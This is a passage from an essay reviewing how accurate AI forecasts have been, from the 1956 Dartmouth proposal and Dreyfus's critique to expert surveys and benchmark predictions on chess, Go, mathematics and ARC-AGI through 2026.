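Armstrong and colleagues judged the plan by what a reader in 1955 could have known, and found it surprisingly good. The organisers were as expert on AI as anyone at the time. Minsky had worked with neural networks, Rochester had designed the first mass-produced general-purpose computer, the IBM 701, and Shannon had founded information theory. They divided the problem into parts and sketched simple models of some. They also knew that exhaustive search was inefficient and that everyday language differs from formal languages. Computers could already do calculations that had required highly trained people, and nobody had reason to suspect that understanding an English sentence would be harder.

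The organisers had often solved complex problems by starting with a simple model and extending it, and they apparently assumed that the same approach would work for intelligence. But the problems they had already solved might have been the easy ones. The IBM 701 also had only 73,728 bits of memory, about 14,000 times less than Turing's guess for the imitation game, so they were assuming that most of the brain's processing was unnecessary. These were reasons to doubt the plan, but they didn't prove it wrong. Armstrong and colleagues conclude that the proposal would have seemed the most reliable estimate of its day, and that the organisers only needed to be more humble. In 2014 they found that all the tasks listed in the proposal had proved much harder than the organisers claimed, and that none was complete.

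This verdict is a little harsh, since the wording promised an advance rather than a solution. But the organisers did badly misjudge the scale of the work. They understood words like "abstraction" informally and could capture some of that understanding in a formal model. They supposed they could capture the rest the same way, although a model of part of a concept doesn't show how much is missing.

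### Dreyfus's objections

Hubert Dreyfus, a philosopher with no background in computing, attacked AI research in *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence*, a 1965 report for the RAND Corporation. He described a cycle in which early success led to grand claims, then to unexpected difficulties and disappointment, and he predicted that the optimism of 1965 would fade too. He argued that people use context to understand ambiguous sentences and that they recognise objects through unconscious processes, while the programs of the time worked quite differently.

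Armstrong and colleagues consider Dreyfus largely right, and for the right reasons. Muehlhauser (2016), who reviewed past AI forecasts for Open Philanthropy, had expected to side with Dreyfus's critics but changed his mind when he read Dreyfus's 1965 report. He found that AI researchers hardly replied to it and often misrepresented it when they did. Even so, a sensible reader in 1965 who judged by credentials had good grounds to trust the experts over an outsider who compared their work to alchemy, and would have reached the wrong answer.

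Dreyfus's wider scepticism has held up less well. He wrote that "the boundary may be near" for computers, and that in the long run researchers would have to think about non-digital machines. But digital computers have since beaten the world chess champion and resolved most of the ambiguous sentences in the Winograd tests.

A narrower version of his claim has held up, namely that the programs of his time could not deal with ambiguity. Muehlhauser points out that Dreyfus often wrote "digital computer" when he meant one programmed with the methods of the 1960s, which relied on explicit rules for handling symbols. Dreyfus did not foresee that a digital computer could learn to deal with ambiguity from examples, as language models have, without anyone writing the rules. Shannon had suggested in 1961 that pattern recognition and translation might need a different type of computer, whose individual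 components had no easily described function. Neural networks fit that description, although they run on ordinary digital hardware.

In the discussion of *AI prediction case study 2*, Armstrong's post about Dreyfus, a commenter objected that forecasters can learn nothing from a man who always predicts failure. If three quarters of the items in a test belong to class A, a program that always answers "A" will be right 75 per cent of the time without having learned anything. Armstrong replied that Dreyfus had also given correct explanations. Those could have helped researchers choose better methods, but not predict when AI would arrive. Someone who said every year from 1950 to 2012 that human-level AI would not arrive within a decade would have been right every time, but would not have known when to change the forecast.

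### Ninety-five dates

In *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To*, Armstrong and Sotala (2012) analysed 257 predictions about AI that researchers at the Singularity Institute had collected from the literature since 1950. Ninety-five gave a date for human-level AI. Armstrong reduced each to a single year: the midpoint if the source gave a range, the year with a 50 per cent chance if it gave probabilities, and the median answer if it was a survey.

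The 95 predicted dates varied widely, with a standard deviation of about 26 years even after excluding those beyond 2100. Thirty-four fell between 16 and 25 years after the prediction, which gives some support to the joke that AI is always twenty years away. Armstrong and Sotala also tested the idea that people expect AI just in time to save them from death. Of the 55 predictions for which they could estimate the predictor's life expectancy, only 12 gave a date within five years of the predictor's expected death.

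Their best-known finding was that experts and non-experts made the same predictions. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, showed that it came from a misread spreadsheet, and both men agreed. The column that they took to identify experts apparently recorded how each person had reached the prediction, and one possible entry was "expert authority". Hans Moravec and Ray Kurzweil therefore appeared on both sides of the comparison. Armstrong recounted the predictions by group:

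| Group | 10 to 25 years ahead | More than 75 years ahead |
|---|---|---|
| AGI researchers | 54% | 8% |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Everyone else | 13% | 50% |

The groups are small, but they seem to differ. People who work on AGI expect it soonest, perhaps because those who think it is near are more likely to choose that career. The corrected data don't show which group is more accurate.

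Armstrong and Sotala also distrusted the predictions because the fifteen that had already failed by 2012 had given dates about as far ahead as the rest. But a prediction made in 2005 could fail by 2012 only if its date was less than seven years ahead, so most of the failed predictions were old. The resemblance suggests that people kept naming dates about twenty years away. It doesn't show that the later dates are wrong, since a twenty-year prediction made in 2010 can't fail before 2030.

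### How optimistic the pioneers were

The collection is also a poor sample of opinion. Muehlhauser found that 46 of the 65 individual forecasts in a later version came from three groups: the earliest AI scientists, a circle of futurists who met through mailing lists in the 1990s, and people whom one interviewer questioned in 2011 and 2012. Researchers who thought AI was far off had less reason to publish a date.

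Some early researchers were very optimistic. In 1962 the mathematician I. J. Good guessed that explosive growth of machine intelligence would come in 1978. By 1970 he expected a machine far more intelligent than any person in about 1994, give or take ten years, so in eight years his estimate had slipped by sixteen. Minsky wrote in 1967 that the problem of creating artificial intelligence would be "substantially solved" within a generation.

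Other famous examples are weaker evidence than they seem. Herbert Simon wrote in 1960 that within twenty years machines would be capable of any work a man can do, but in the same passage he expected people to keep an advantage in jobs that involve rough surroundings or personal contact. In 1970 *Life* magazine quoted Minsky as predicting a machine with average human intelligence in three to eight years. Minsky denied saying it, and the article carelessly called Alan Turing "Ronald". Muehlhauser reads the boom of the early 1980s as mainly about expert systems that companies could sell. The collection has only three individual predictions of human-level AI from 1971 to 1992, and all three extrapolated computing power.

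A 1972 survey is better evidence of ordinary opinion. Donald Michie, a British AI researcher, reported the views of 67 British and American computer scientists working in or near AI. Of those who answered, 27 per cent expected human-level computing systems within 20 years, 32 per cent in 20 to 50 years, and 42 per cent later than that. AI Impacts' *Michie Survey* notes that his paper gives little detail about the method and that it is unclear whether Michie ran the poll himself.

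Grace (2015), in *Michie and overoptimism*, counts 63 answers to Michie's survey, while the collection contains only eleven other predictions from before 1980. She puts the median at fifty years, longer than in almost every later survey. The answer options were far apart, so some who chose fifty years may have meant thirty-five. Still, most of these scientists did not think AI was twenty years away. But they had watched the field struggle since the Dartmouth project, so we can't infer from their answers what researchers believed in 1956.

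### Why expertise helps so little

Psychologists who compared many professions found that the quality of expert judgement depends most on the task. Experts do well when problems repeat, when they can divide a problem into parts, and above all when they soon learn whether they were right. A weather forecaster who gives a 70 per cent chance of rain finds out the next day whether it rained, and can compare hundreds of such forecasts with the weather. Someone who predicts that AGI will arrive in twenty years gets only one result, perhaps decades later, and cannot use it to improve the next prediction.

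AGI forecasters also disagree about what they are predicting, and they have no earlier case of AGI to learn from. Armstrong and colleagues distinguish progress by grind, which needs only labour and money, from progress by insight, which needs new ideas. People can predict grind fairly well, such as how much labour it takes to enter facts into Cyc. But nobody can schedule a new idea, and mathematicians seldom try to predict when someone will prove the Riemann hypothesis. A forecaster who derives a date from computer speed, as Moravec did, assumes that AGI needs no further insight.

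Experts can improve their chances of being right by building an explicit model and making shorter-term predictions along the way. In 1999 Kurzweil published many predictions about technology in 2009. Nine volunteers assessed them for Armstrong and colleagues and rated 42 per cent true or weakly true, which is respectable because many were specific. Kurzweil's own reviews credited him with 102 out of 108, or 127 out of 147. He did not seem to learn much from the results, which is a reason to trust his trend lines more than his judgement. In *Accuracy of AI Predictions*, AI Impacts takes a milder view than Armstrong and Sotala did. It considers AI predictions less reliable than many other kinds but still fairly informative.

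### Large surveys and their wording

AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace, has asked authors at leading AI conferences for their forecasts since 2016, rather than relying on people who volunteer a date in public. *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* presents the fourth round, carried out in December 2024 and published in September 2026. The dates below are when the combined answers reach a 50 per cent chance that AI can, unaided, do every task better and more cheaply than human workers.

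| Survey | Respondents | 50% date, all tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 |
| 2022 | 738 | 2059 |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 |
| 2024 | 1,580 | 2042 |

The forecast date barely moved in the first six years, then came twelve years closer in the next year. Progress in language models surprised most experts in 2022 and 2023, according to Planned Obsolescence, so the recent forecasts underestimated progress, the opposite of the error made in the 1960s. All these forecasts assume that no disaster interrupts scientific work, as AI Impacts' *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?* explains.

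The surveys also asked about occupations instead of tasks. AI Impacts calls labour fully automated when machines could do any occupation better and more cheaply than people. Occupations are made up of tasks, so machines that can do every task should be able to do every occupation, and the date for occupations should be no later than the date for tasks. But in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues reported 2116 for occupations in the 2023 survey, compared with 2164 the year before. In the 2024 survey the date for occupations was 2098, 56 years after the 2042 date for tasks. The Hungarian news site Portfolio, in *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), reports that the researchers don't know why the gap is so large. The gap is almost three times the 19 years by which the date for tasks moved between 2016 and 2024, so quoting 2042 alone leaves out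 a large part of the uncertainty.

Individual answers also vary a great deal. AI Impacts' *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* recommends reporting two points instead of a median. It combines the forecasts for tasks and occupations, and suggests saying that experts see a 20 per cent chance of full automation by 2048 and an 80 per cent chance by 2103.

### Who answers

For the 2024 round, AI Impacts wrote to 19,874 addresses and received 2,052 replies, about 10 per cent. Portfolio adds that researchers at the leading AI companies are probably under-represented, because their employers publish less than they used to. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) warns of a bias in the other direction, since people optimistic about AI may be more likely to become AI researchers.

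Company staff seem to expect faster progress. For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 researchers in 2025 and found academics more sceptical about explosive growth than staff at the leading companies. Sacher, Cotter and colleagues (2026), in *The AI expectations gap*, report that 91 per cent of Anthropic's staff expect AI to be able to make a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, compared with 39 per cent of American adults. Anthropic's staff see new models before the public does, but they have also chosen to work for a company whose future depends on rapid progress, and the survey can't separate these two influences.

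*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) describes the Forecasting Research Institute's monthly surveys of a standing panel of computer scientists, economists and other specialists. The surveys allow the institute to follow changes in opinion and score short-term forecasts. In *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026), the institute reported a median forecast of an 80 per cent chance that most panellists will agree before 2100 that AGI exists. If that happens, the median expert expects it in 2050, and the median superforecaster, someone with an outstanding record in forecasting contests, expects it in 2047. The definition is demanding because AGI must outperform 90 per cent of the professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation.

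The 2050 date is conditional on AGI arriving this century. Someone who holds both median views therefore gives AGI a 40 per cent chance by 2050, half of the 80 per cent chance for the century, and a 50 per cent chance only some years later.

Panellists are also asked to predict what other panellists will say, which isn't the same as predicting what will happen. *Introducing LEAP* records a correction to one result, which the institute had presented as a 23 per cent probability of rapid progress by 2030. The average expert had actually predicted that 23 per cent of panellists would say in 2030 that rapid progress was the closest description. An expert could be certain of that prediction and still believe that those panellists would be wrong.

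### Failed forecasts and open ones

Open Philanthropy's *How accurate do long-range (≥10yr) forecasts tend to be* looked at forecasts on all subjects and found that most were too vague to grade or gave no degree of confidence. AI forecasts have the same faults. Minsky said in 1961 that machines "may" surpass people within his lifetime, so nothing that happened before his death in 2016 could have proved him wrong. The forecasts below are clear enough to compare with events.

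| Forecast | Date | Status in October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Good, 1962 | 1978 | Failed |
| Simon, 1960, as worded | 1980 | Failed |
| Michie's survey, 27% of answers | by 1992 | Failed |
| Good, 1970 | 1984 to 2004 | Failed |
| Michie's survey, 32% of answers | 1992 to 2022 | Failed under almost any definition |
| Elon Musk: AI smarter than any human | end of 2025 | Failed |
| Michie's survey, 42% of answers | after 2022 | Open |
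| AI Impacts, 2024 round | 2042 (tasks) or 2098 (occupations) | Open |
| Forecasting Research Institute, 2026 | 2047 or 2050, if before 2100 | Open |

The verdict on Musk comes from AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026), which counts one success among its five settled forecasts. It picks the most publicized predictions, so that rate is weak evidence about forecasters in general.

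A forecast given as a probability is harder to grade than one given as a date. At a 2009 conference on AGI, the median participant gave a 10 per cent chance of human-level AI by 2020, according to a table in *Superintelligence Reading Group 2*. It did not arrive by then, which was the likelier outcome under that forecast. Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions* gives a 25 per cent chance by 2027, 50 per cent by 2034 and 75 per cent by 2045 for AI that can do 90 per cent of knowledge-work jobs. Having no such system at the end of 2027 would be only weak evidence against the forecast, and still having none in 2045 would be stronger evidence.

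Whether some of these forecasts are still open depends on how AGI is defined. The website Cybernews polled 103 AI researchers in early October 2026, defining AGI as a system that performs a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person, including tasks it was not trained for. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*, a Romanian news report, says that 22.3 per cent thought AGI already existed, 24.3 per cent expected it within two years, and 19.4 per cent expected it in three to five. Together these groups make up 68 people. But 54 of the 103 said that AGI requires a fundamental discovery, so at least 19 of the 68 must have been among them. Unless those people thought the discovery had already been made, they were predicting that it would be made within five years.

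If the researchers who say that AGI already exists are right, the median estimate of fifty years in Michie's 1972 survey of computer scientists was only a few years too early, and was more accurate than the predictions of Good, Simon and Minsky. The AI Impacts surveys require machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people, and nobody can yet say how far off the 1972 estimate was by that standard.

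## How well estimates of particular tasks have done

Predictions about a single task are easier to grade than dates for AGI, because people can usually agree on whether a machine has done the task, such as beating the world chess champion. Grading them also shows whether people can at least judge which parts of the problem are hard, which anyone drawing up a roadmap has to do.

### Chess and the summer of 1966

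In November 1957 Herbert Simon gave a speech, written with Allen Newell, to a banquet of operations researchers in Pittsburgh. The printed version, *Heuristic Problem Solving* (1958), includes four predictions for the next ten years. A computer would become world chess champion, unless the rules barred it, would discover and prove an important new theorem, and would write music that critics accepted as having considerable aesthetic value. Most theories in psychology would take the form of computer programs or qualitative statements.

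In 1957, Simon and Newell predicted that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years. They based this on the pace of research and the programs of the day, which included one that could find proofs, one that played checkers fairly well, and several that could play basic chess. Simon warned that successful examples were still very few. Conversable Economist's *1957 When Machines That Think Learn and Create Arrived* (2020) recounts that IBM's Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov only in 1997, on vastly more powerful computers. The forecast did not account for the need for more computing power, which would have grown 32-fold in ten years and about a million-fold in forty if it doubled every two years.

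The prediction about theorems is harder to grade. In 1996 a program proved the Robbins conjecture, an algebra problem open since the 1930s, but mathematicians can disagree about whether the result was important. Even if it was, the prediction missed its 1967 deadline by decades.

Seymour Papert's plan for computer vision at MIT has become an even more famous failure. Jayatilaka (2023), in *The summer vision project*, describes it as a plan to solve most open problems in computer vision in one summer. Papert promised much less in the memo itself, *The Summer Vision Project* (1966). He wanted the laboratory's summer workers to build "a significant part of a visual system". By the end of July, the system was to analyse scenes of non-overlapping balls, bricks and cylinders against a plain background. In August the workers would move on to objects with complex surfaces, such as a cigarette packet,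 and then to tools and cups.

These goals were still ambitious. The memo is dated July 7, which left less than four weeks for the balls and bricks. It names eleven people, who together could do less than two person-years of work by the end of August, about as much as the Dartmouth organisers had planned for. Papert chose the task partly because it could be divided into parts that people could work on independently. But he also noted that separating objects from their background could not in practice be done independently of describing their surfaces, so the division was doubtful from the start.

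More than three years later, the same laboratory was still working on vision, as Minsky and Papert's *1968–1969 Progress Report* (1969) describes in detail. The continued work doesn't show which of the 1966 goals the workers missed. Computers could not reliably name everyday objects in ordinary photographs, a harder task than any in the memo, until neural networks improved sharply in 2012.

### Go

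Forecasts for Go, by contrast, were too pessimistic. Go has far more possible moves than chess, and in 1997 David Fotland, who had written one of the strongest Go programs, called brute-force search worthless for it. The astrophysicist Piet Hut said it might take a hundred years or longer for a computer to beat people. In 2014 Rémi Coulom, the author of the leading program Crazy Stone, guessed ten years, though he said he didn't like to make predictions. DeepMind's AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players, in March 2016.

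None of 33 winners of the Turing Award, computing's highest honour, predicted in June 2012 that a computer would beat people at Go within ten years. Extrapolating from the past progress of Go programs would have given a better estimate. According to a comment in *June 2012 0 33 Turing Award winners predict computers*, the program Zen then held the amateur rank of 5 dan, programs had been gaining about one rank a year for decades, and fewer than five ranks separated Zen from the best player. At that rate, a program would catch up in about five years, and AlphaGo took slightly less than four. The Go programmer Hiroshi Yamashita had extrapolated the trend in 2011 and was one year off.

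Extrapolation did not always work so well. In 2014 the philosopher Nick Bostrom also assumed a gain of one rank a year and estimated that Go programs would need about a decade to beat the human champion. To predict the date, forecasters must judge both the rate of improvement and how far the best programs are from the champion.

Feng-hsiung Hsu, the chief engineer of Deep Blue, said in 2007 that a machine could play Go at the top level within about ten years. He was right about the timing, but he expected the machine to rely mainly on brute-force search, whereas AlphaGo used neural networks to choose which moves to examine.

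### Mathematics and programming

Since 2021 researchers have run contests in which people forecast how well AI systems will score on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test problems. Jacob Steinhardt, a computer scientist at Berkeley, commissioned professional forecasters to predict the best scores on four benchmarks for June 2022 and the three following years. One was MATH, a set of mathematics competition problems, on which the best system at the time of the forecasts scored 6.9 per cent.

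The forecasters predicted a score of 12.7 per cent for June 2022, but Steinhardt's *AI forecasting one year in* (2022) reports that the actual score was 50.3 per cent. They had predicted just over 50 per cent for 2025, which Steinhardt had found surprisingly high, so progress was three years ahead of their forecast. He had also paid another group with a good record about $2,500 for a forecast, and 50.3 per cent was near the 75th percentile of that group's forecast for 2026.

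The size of the 2022 error depended on luck, though. Google announced Minerva, the model that achieved the score, on the day the forecasts fell due. The previous best was about 7 per cent, so if Google had waited one more day, the forecast of 12.7 per cent would have been too high.

*AI forecasting two years in* (Steinhardt, 2023) reports better results for the second year. By then Steinhardt had entered his own forecast, and the new MATH score of 69.6 per cent fell at its 41st percentile, close to the middle. Most of the sources of improvement he had listed, such as larger models and better step-by-step reasoning, did contribute, though he had forgotten that larger models would also train on more data. He made only two forecasts, so his success is weak evidence that specialists can do well when they estimate each source of progress separately.

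The test conditions affect this record too. A commenter pointed out that a version of GPT-4 that could run code had scored 84.3 per cent soon afterwards. This didn't count because the rules prohibited calculators. Someone with a computer can solve many contest problems by trying every possible answer, without much mathematical insight.

The Forecasting Research Institute held a larger tournament in 2022, with 169 participants. They forecast, among other things, when AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the best school students. AI systems reached that level in July 2025. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that superforecasters had given this outcome a probability of 2.3 per cent, and specialists 8.6 per cent.

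Both groups also underestimated progress on MATH and on two tests of general knowledge and reading. Superforecasters gave the four outcomes probabilities of 9.3, 7.2, 20.1 and 2.3 per cent. If the outcomes were independent, the chance of all four would be about 1 in 32,000 by these figures and 1 in 500 by the specialists'. But all four depended on the same improvement in language models, so the errors count as little more than one mistake, since anyone who underestimated that improvement was likely to be wrong about all of them.

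The Forecasting Research Institute's later panel made a similar mistake about LiveCodeBench Pro, a set of problems from programming contests. In late 2025 the median expert predicted that the best score on its hardest problems would be 14 per cent in 2026 and 33 per cent by the end of 2030. *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33 per cent soon after the survey closed.

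The test had only fifteen hard problems, as a commenter on the report explains, so solving a few more could look like five years of progress in a few weeks. The forecast of 14 per cent meant about two problems solved, and GPT-5.2 solved five. The four best earlier models had solved only one each, but together they had solved three different problems. The experts did underestimate the score, but a difference of three problems is weak evidence of how large their error was.

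| Forecast | Forecaster and date | Outcome | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computer is chess champion by 1967 | Simon and Newell, 1957 | 1997 | 30 years too early |
| System names tools and cups, August 1966 at the earliest | Papert, 1966 | Reliable in ordinary photographs after 2012 | Decades too early, by that harder standard |
| Computer beats people at Go in 100 years or more | Hut, 1997 | 2016 | At least 81 years too late |
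| The same, in about 10 years | Hsu, 2007 | 2016 | Correct |
| The same, in about 10 years | Coulom, 2014 | 2016 | About 8 years too late |
| 12.7% on MATH by June 2022 | Professional forecasters, 2021 | 50.3% | 37.6 points too low |
| Olympiad gold by 2025: 2.3% or 8.6% likely | Superforecasters or specialists, 2022 | July 2025 | Happened despite low odds |
| 14% on LiveCodeBench Pro (hard) in 2026 | Median expert, late 2025 | At least 33% | At least 19 points too low |

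### Ranking tasks by difficulty

A poor forecast of dates could still help researchers choose a subproblem if it put the tasks in the right order. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* describes a survey of 421 people that allows a small check. At the start of 2025, they predicted the best scores at the end of the year on several benchmarks, including these four:

| Benchmark | Task | Score when the survey began | Median forecast | Result |
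|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | Fixing faults in real software | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench | Cybersecurity contests | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld | Simple computer tasks | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath | Very hard mathematics | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |

The forecasters correctly ordered five of the six pairs formed by the four tests, and were wrong only about SWE-bench and Cybench. Their numerical forecast for FrontierMath was very accurate, but their ranking was no better than one copied from the tests' starting scores.

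Hans Moravec proposed a rule for ranking tasks by difficulty before any computer has been tested on them. In *Mind Children* (1988), he wrote that it is comparatively easy to make computers perform like adults on intelligence tests or at checkers, but difficult or impossible to give them a one-year-old's skills in perception and movement. This became known as Moravec's paradox. He argued that people find seeing and moving easy because these skills evolved over hundreds of millions of years and the brain does the work unconsciously. Abstract reasoning has had very little time to evolve, so people are not very good at it and find it hard.

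Early AI fits this pattern well. Programs proved theorems and played checkers in the 1950s, while a decade later Papert's group was still trying to get computers to recognise bricks. More recently, GPT-5 scored much higher in mathematics than in visual processing on the scale in *A Definition of AGI*.

Recent critics object that such examples are selected for being surprising. Tasks can be easy or hard for people and easy or hard for machines, but people who cite the paradox mention only those that are hard for one and easy for the other. They leave out tasks that are easy for both, such as sorting a short list of names, and tasks that are hard for both, such as proving the Riemann hypothesis. A fair test would choose a large sample of tasks without looking at the results, then check whether difficulty for people predicts difficulty for machines.

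The order of later successes also fits the claim poorly. Neural networks became good at two perceptual tasks, classifying photographs and recognising speech, in the 2010s, years before any program could solve most of the reasoning problems in MATH.

Moravec's explanation also has a gap, because the age of an ability does not measure how hard it was to evolve. Vision may be old because it was easy to evolve and useful early. The amount of training data may explain the current pattern better. People have left an enormous written record of their reasoning, but no comparable record of the forces their fingers apply when they tie a shoelace.

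Robots have made uneven progress. Dreyfus reportedly doubted in the 1960s that a digital computer could move an arm fast enough to play table tennis. In 2024 Google DeepMind's robot won 13 of 29 matches against people, beating all the beginners and losing to all the most advanced players. Waymo's driverless taxis, whose work is almost entirely perception and movement, carry paying passengers in several American cities. Robots have made less progress on housework. When 1X opened orders for its household robot Neo in October 2025, for delivery from 2026, it planned to have people steer the robot remotely through chores it hadn't learned. Making coffee in a stranger's kitchen, the task in the Wozniak test, involves objects and layouts that vary far more than a table-tennis table does.

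### Tests built to be hard

Some benchmark makers try to choose problems that AI will not be able to solve for years. Each of these benchmarks is therefore an estimate of difficulty, and several have lasted much less time than their makers hoped.

FrontierMath contains several hundred original problems, ranging from advanced undergraduate level to ones that even winners of the Fields Medal, the most famous prize in mathematics, find challenging. In Epoch AI's *How well do humans perform on FrontierMath?*, about forty strong mathematics students and specialists competed in eight teams and had four and a half hours to answer 23 questions. OpenAI's small model o4-mini beat the average team but solved fewer problems than all the teams combined.

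FrontierMath's hardest group of problems, Tier 4, came out in July 2025, when the best system scored about 5 per cent. In September 2026 GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6 per cent, then solved the last problem that no AI had solved, and Epoch AI declared the tier saturated, according to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (September 2026). Between those dates, Epoch AI had reduced the set from 50 problems to 43, in an update that addressed errors in 42 per cent of all FrontierMath problems, according to its *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (June 2026).

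These corrections can't explain most of the rise. Suppose every correct answer to 42 per cent of the original Tier 4 problems was marked wrong, which is surely too pessimistic. A perfect system would then have scored 58 per cent on the old set, and a score of 5 per cent would correspond to about 9 per cent on sound problems. The score would still have risen from about 9 to 97.6 per cent in fourteen months.

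The ARC-AGI benchmarks grew out of Chollet's grid puzzles. The winner of a public contest in 2020 solved about 20 per cent of the hidden puzzles. In 2026 the ARC Prize Foundation verified a score of 98 per cent for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, at 52 cents a puzzle, though on a different hidden set. The foundation introduced harder puzzles, ARC-AGI-2, in 2025 and puzzle games, ARC-AGI-3, in March 2026.

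| Benchmark | Early best score | Later best score | Change in the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 | about 20% (2020) | 98% (2026) | Different hidden puzzles |
| FrontierMath Tier 4 | about 5% (July 2025) | 97.6% (September 2026) | Corrected, and cut from 50 problems to 43 |
| ARC-AGI-3, standard harness | 0.5% (March 2026) | 62.7% (September 2026) | None in the harness |
| ARC-AGI-3, harness with OpenAI's features | none | 99.9% (September 2026) | Better management of the model's context |

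People can solve all the environments in ARC-AGI-3. The ARC Prize Foundation's *Claude Opus 5* (July 2026) reports that the best score rose from 0.5 per cent in March to 30.16 per cent in July, when Claude Opus 5 appeared. Astra later scored 62.7 per cent. It also scored 99.9 per cent, but with a different harness, so that result is not comparable with the earlier scores.

### What a solved test shows

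When a system solves a test that people thought was hard, the task may have been easier than they thought, the test may have measured less than they intended, or methods may have improved. These explanations have different implications for AGI, and more than one can apply to the same test.

Chess is the clearest case of a test that measured less than intended. Deep Blue beat the world champion but could do nothing except play chess, although many people had assumed that a machine that could do this would be broadly intelligent. The Winograd sentences also turned out not to require full common sense. One way to detect that a test is too narrow is to check whether a system that passes it fails at other tasks that should require the same ability.

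A high score can also come from having seen the problems before. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* (September 2026) describes an audit of that benchmark, which OpenAI released in February 2026. OpenAI found that some problems had appeared in models' training data and that others had faulty tests that rejected correct solutions. At least 59.4 per cent of the 138 problems it checked had such tests. That is about 82 of the benchmark's 500 problems, so a system that solved every problem correctly might score only about 84 per cent. Scores at the end of 2025 fell short of the forecast of 88 per cent. Epoch AI had earlier doubted that flawed problems were the reason, but the audit makes that explanation much more plausible.

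Researchers can judge whether a task was easier than people thought by how much the successful method differs from older ones. To achieve Minerva's large gain on MATH, Google trained an existing language model further on mathematical text, had it write out its steps, and took a majority vote over many answers. This needed no new theory of mathematical reasoning, and the ideas were all available or nearly so when the forecasters guessed 12.7 per cent. The forecasters therefore overestimated how much researchers still had to discover.

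AlphaGo depended more on better methods, because it learned to judge positions that earlier programs had judged badly. Chollet defined difficulty relative to a learner's knowledge and training. By that definition, a problem can become easier without changing, and a forecaster who asks only how hard the problem looks will miss this.

Problems that are easy to test are running out. In a note of May 2026, listed in Epoch AI's *AI in math*, Greg Burnham argued that a new reasoning benchmark has to give up at least one of four features: text-only questions, short tasks, easy grading, and human experts outperforming AI. The remaining gaps in ability therefore tend to lie in work that is slow or hard to judge, and forecasts about such work will be harder to check.

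### Which way the errors lean

The forecasts of 1957 and 1966 were too optimistic. Most of the well-known forecasts about Go from 1997 to 2014 were too pessimistic, as were those from 2021 to 2025 about mathematics, general knowledge and contest programming. But forecasters have not become more cautious about everything. In Steinhardt's contest, systems improved more slowly than forecast at recognising pictures altered to deceive them. The Forecasting Research Institute's participants were too pessimistic only about certain AI benchmarks. They were too optimistic about green hydrogen, which cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024 compared with median forecasts of $4.50 and $3.50.

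Enthusiasts still overestimate progress. *2025 in AI predictions* records a forecast that AI would score 75 per cent on Humanity's Last Exam, a large set of expert-level questions, by the end of 2025. The best score was 37.2 per cent, so the error was as large as the one on MATH in 2022, but in the opposite direction.

The 421 people surveyed did better than either extreme on most benchmarks, perhaps because half of them already expected machines that could outdo human workers at every task by 2030. But they predicted that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI would have combined annualised revenue of $16 billion, and the actual figure was $30.4 billion. Ajeya Cotra, who came third in that survey, made new forecasts in January 2026. By early March, her forecast for the length of software task that AI could complete already looked too low, according to Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026*. She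 also thought her prediction that AI couldn't get a paper into a top mathematics journal had failed, but on a closer look she found the case ambiguous.

Some of the apparent pessimism comes from the way people choose and grade questions. A benchmark record can't fall, so when the record on MATH was 6.9 per cent, a forecast of 12.7 per cent could be at most 5.8 points too high, but up to 87.3 points too low. We should expect cautious forecasts about a new test to be slightly wrong when they are too high and very wrong when they are too low.

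For questions about when something will happen, an early count of results also includes too many cases of unexpectedly fast progress. If AI had not won Olympiad gold by 2025, the question would still be open, and forecasters who expected it in 2025 would not yet be counted as wrong. Likewise, the LiveCodeBench forecast for 2026 was proved wrong almost at once because the score had already passed it, whereas a forecast that was too high could not be proved wrong until the end of the year.

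People repeat predictions that make good stories, so famous failures distort the record further. The legend of the summer vision project is more extreme than Papert's memo, and Hut's prediction of a hundred years is more entertaining than Hsu's correct prediction of ten. Grace found the same problem with predicted dates for AGI. The 2022 tournament avoids much of this selection because the organisers fixed the questions in advance. On its 38 settled questions, about AI and other subjects, superforecasters and specialists were about equally accurate, but individuals in both groups failed to beat the simple rules of assuming that nothing changes or continuing the current trend. The median of their forecasts was considerably more accurate than a typical individual's forecast, but still did not beat continuing the trend.
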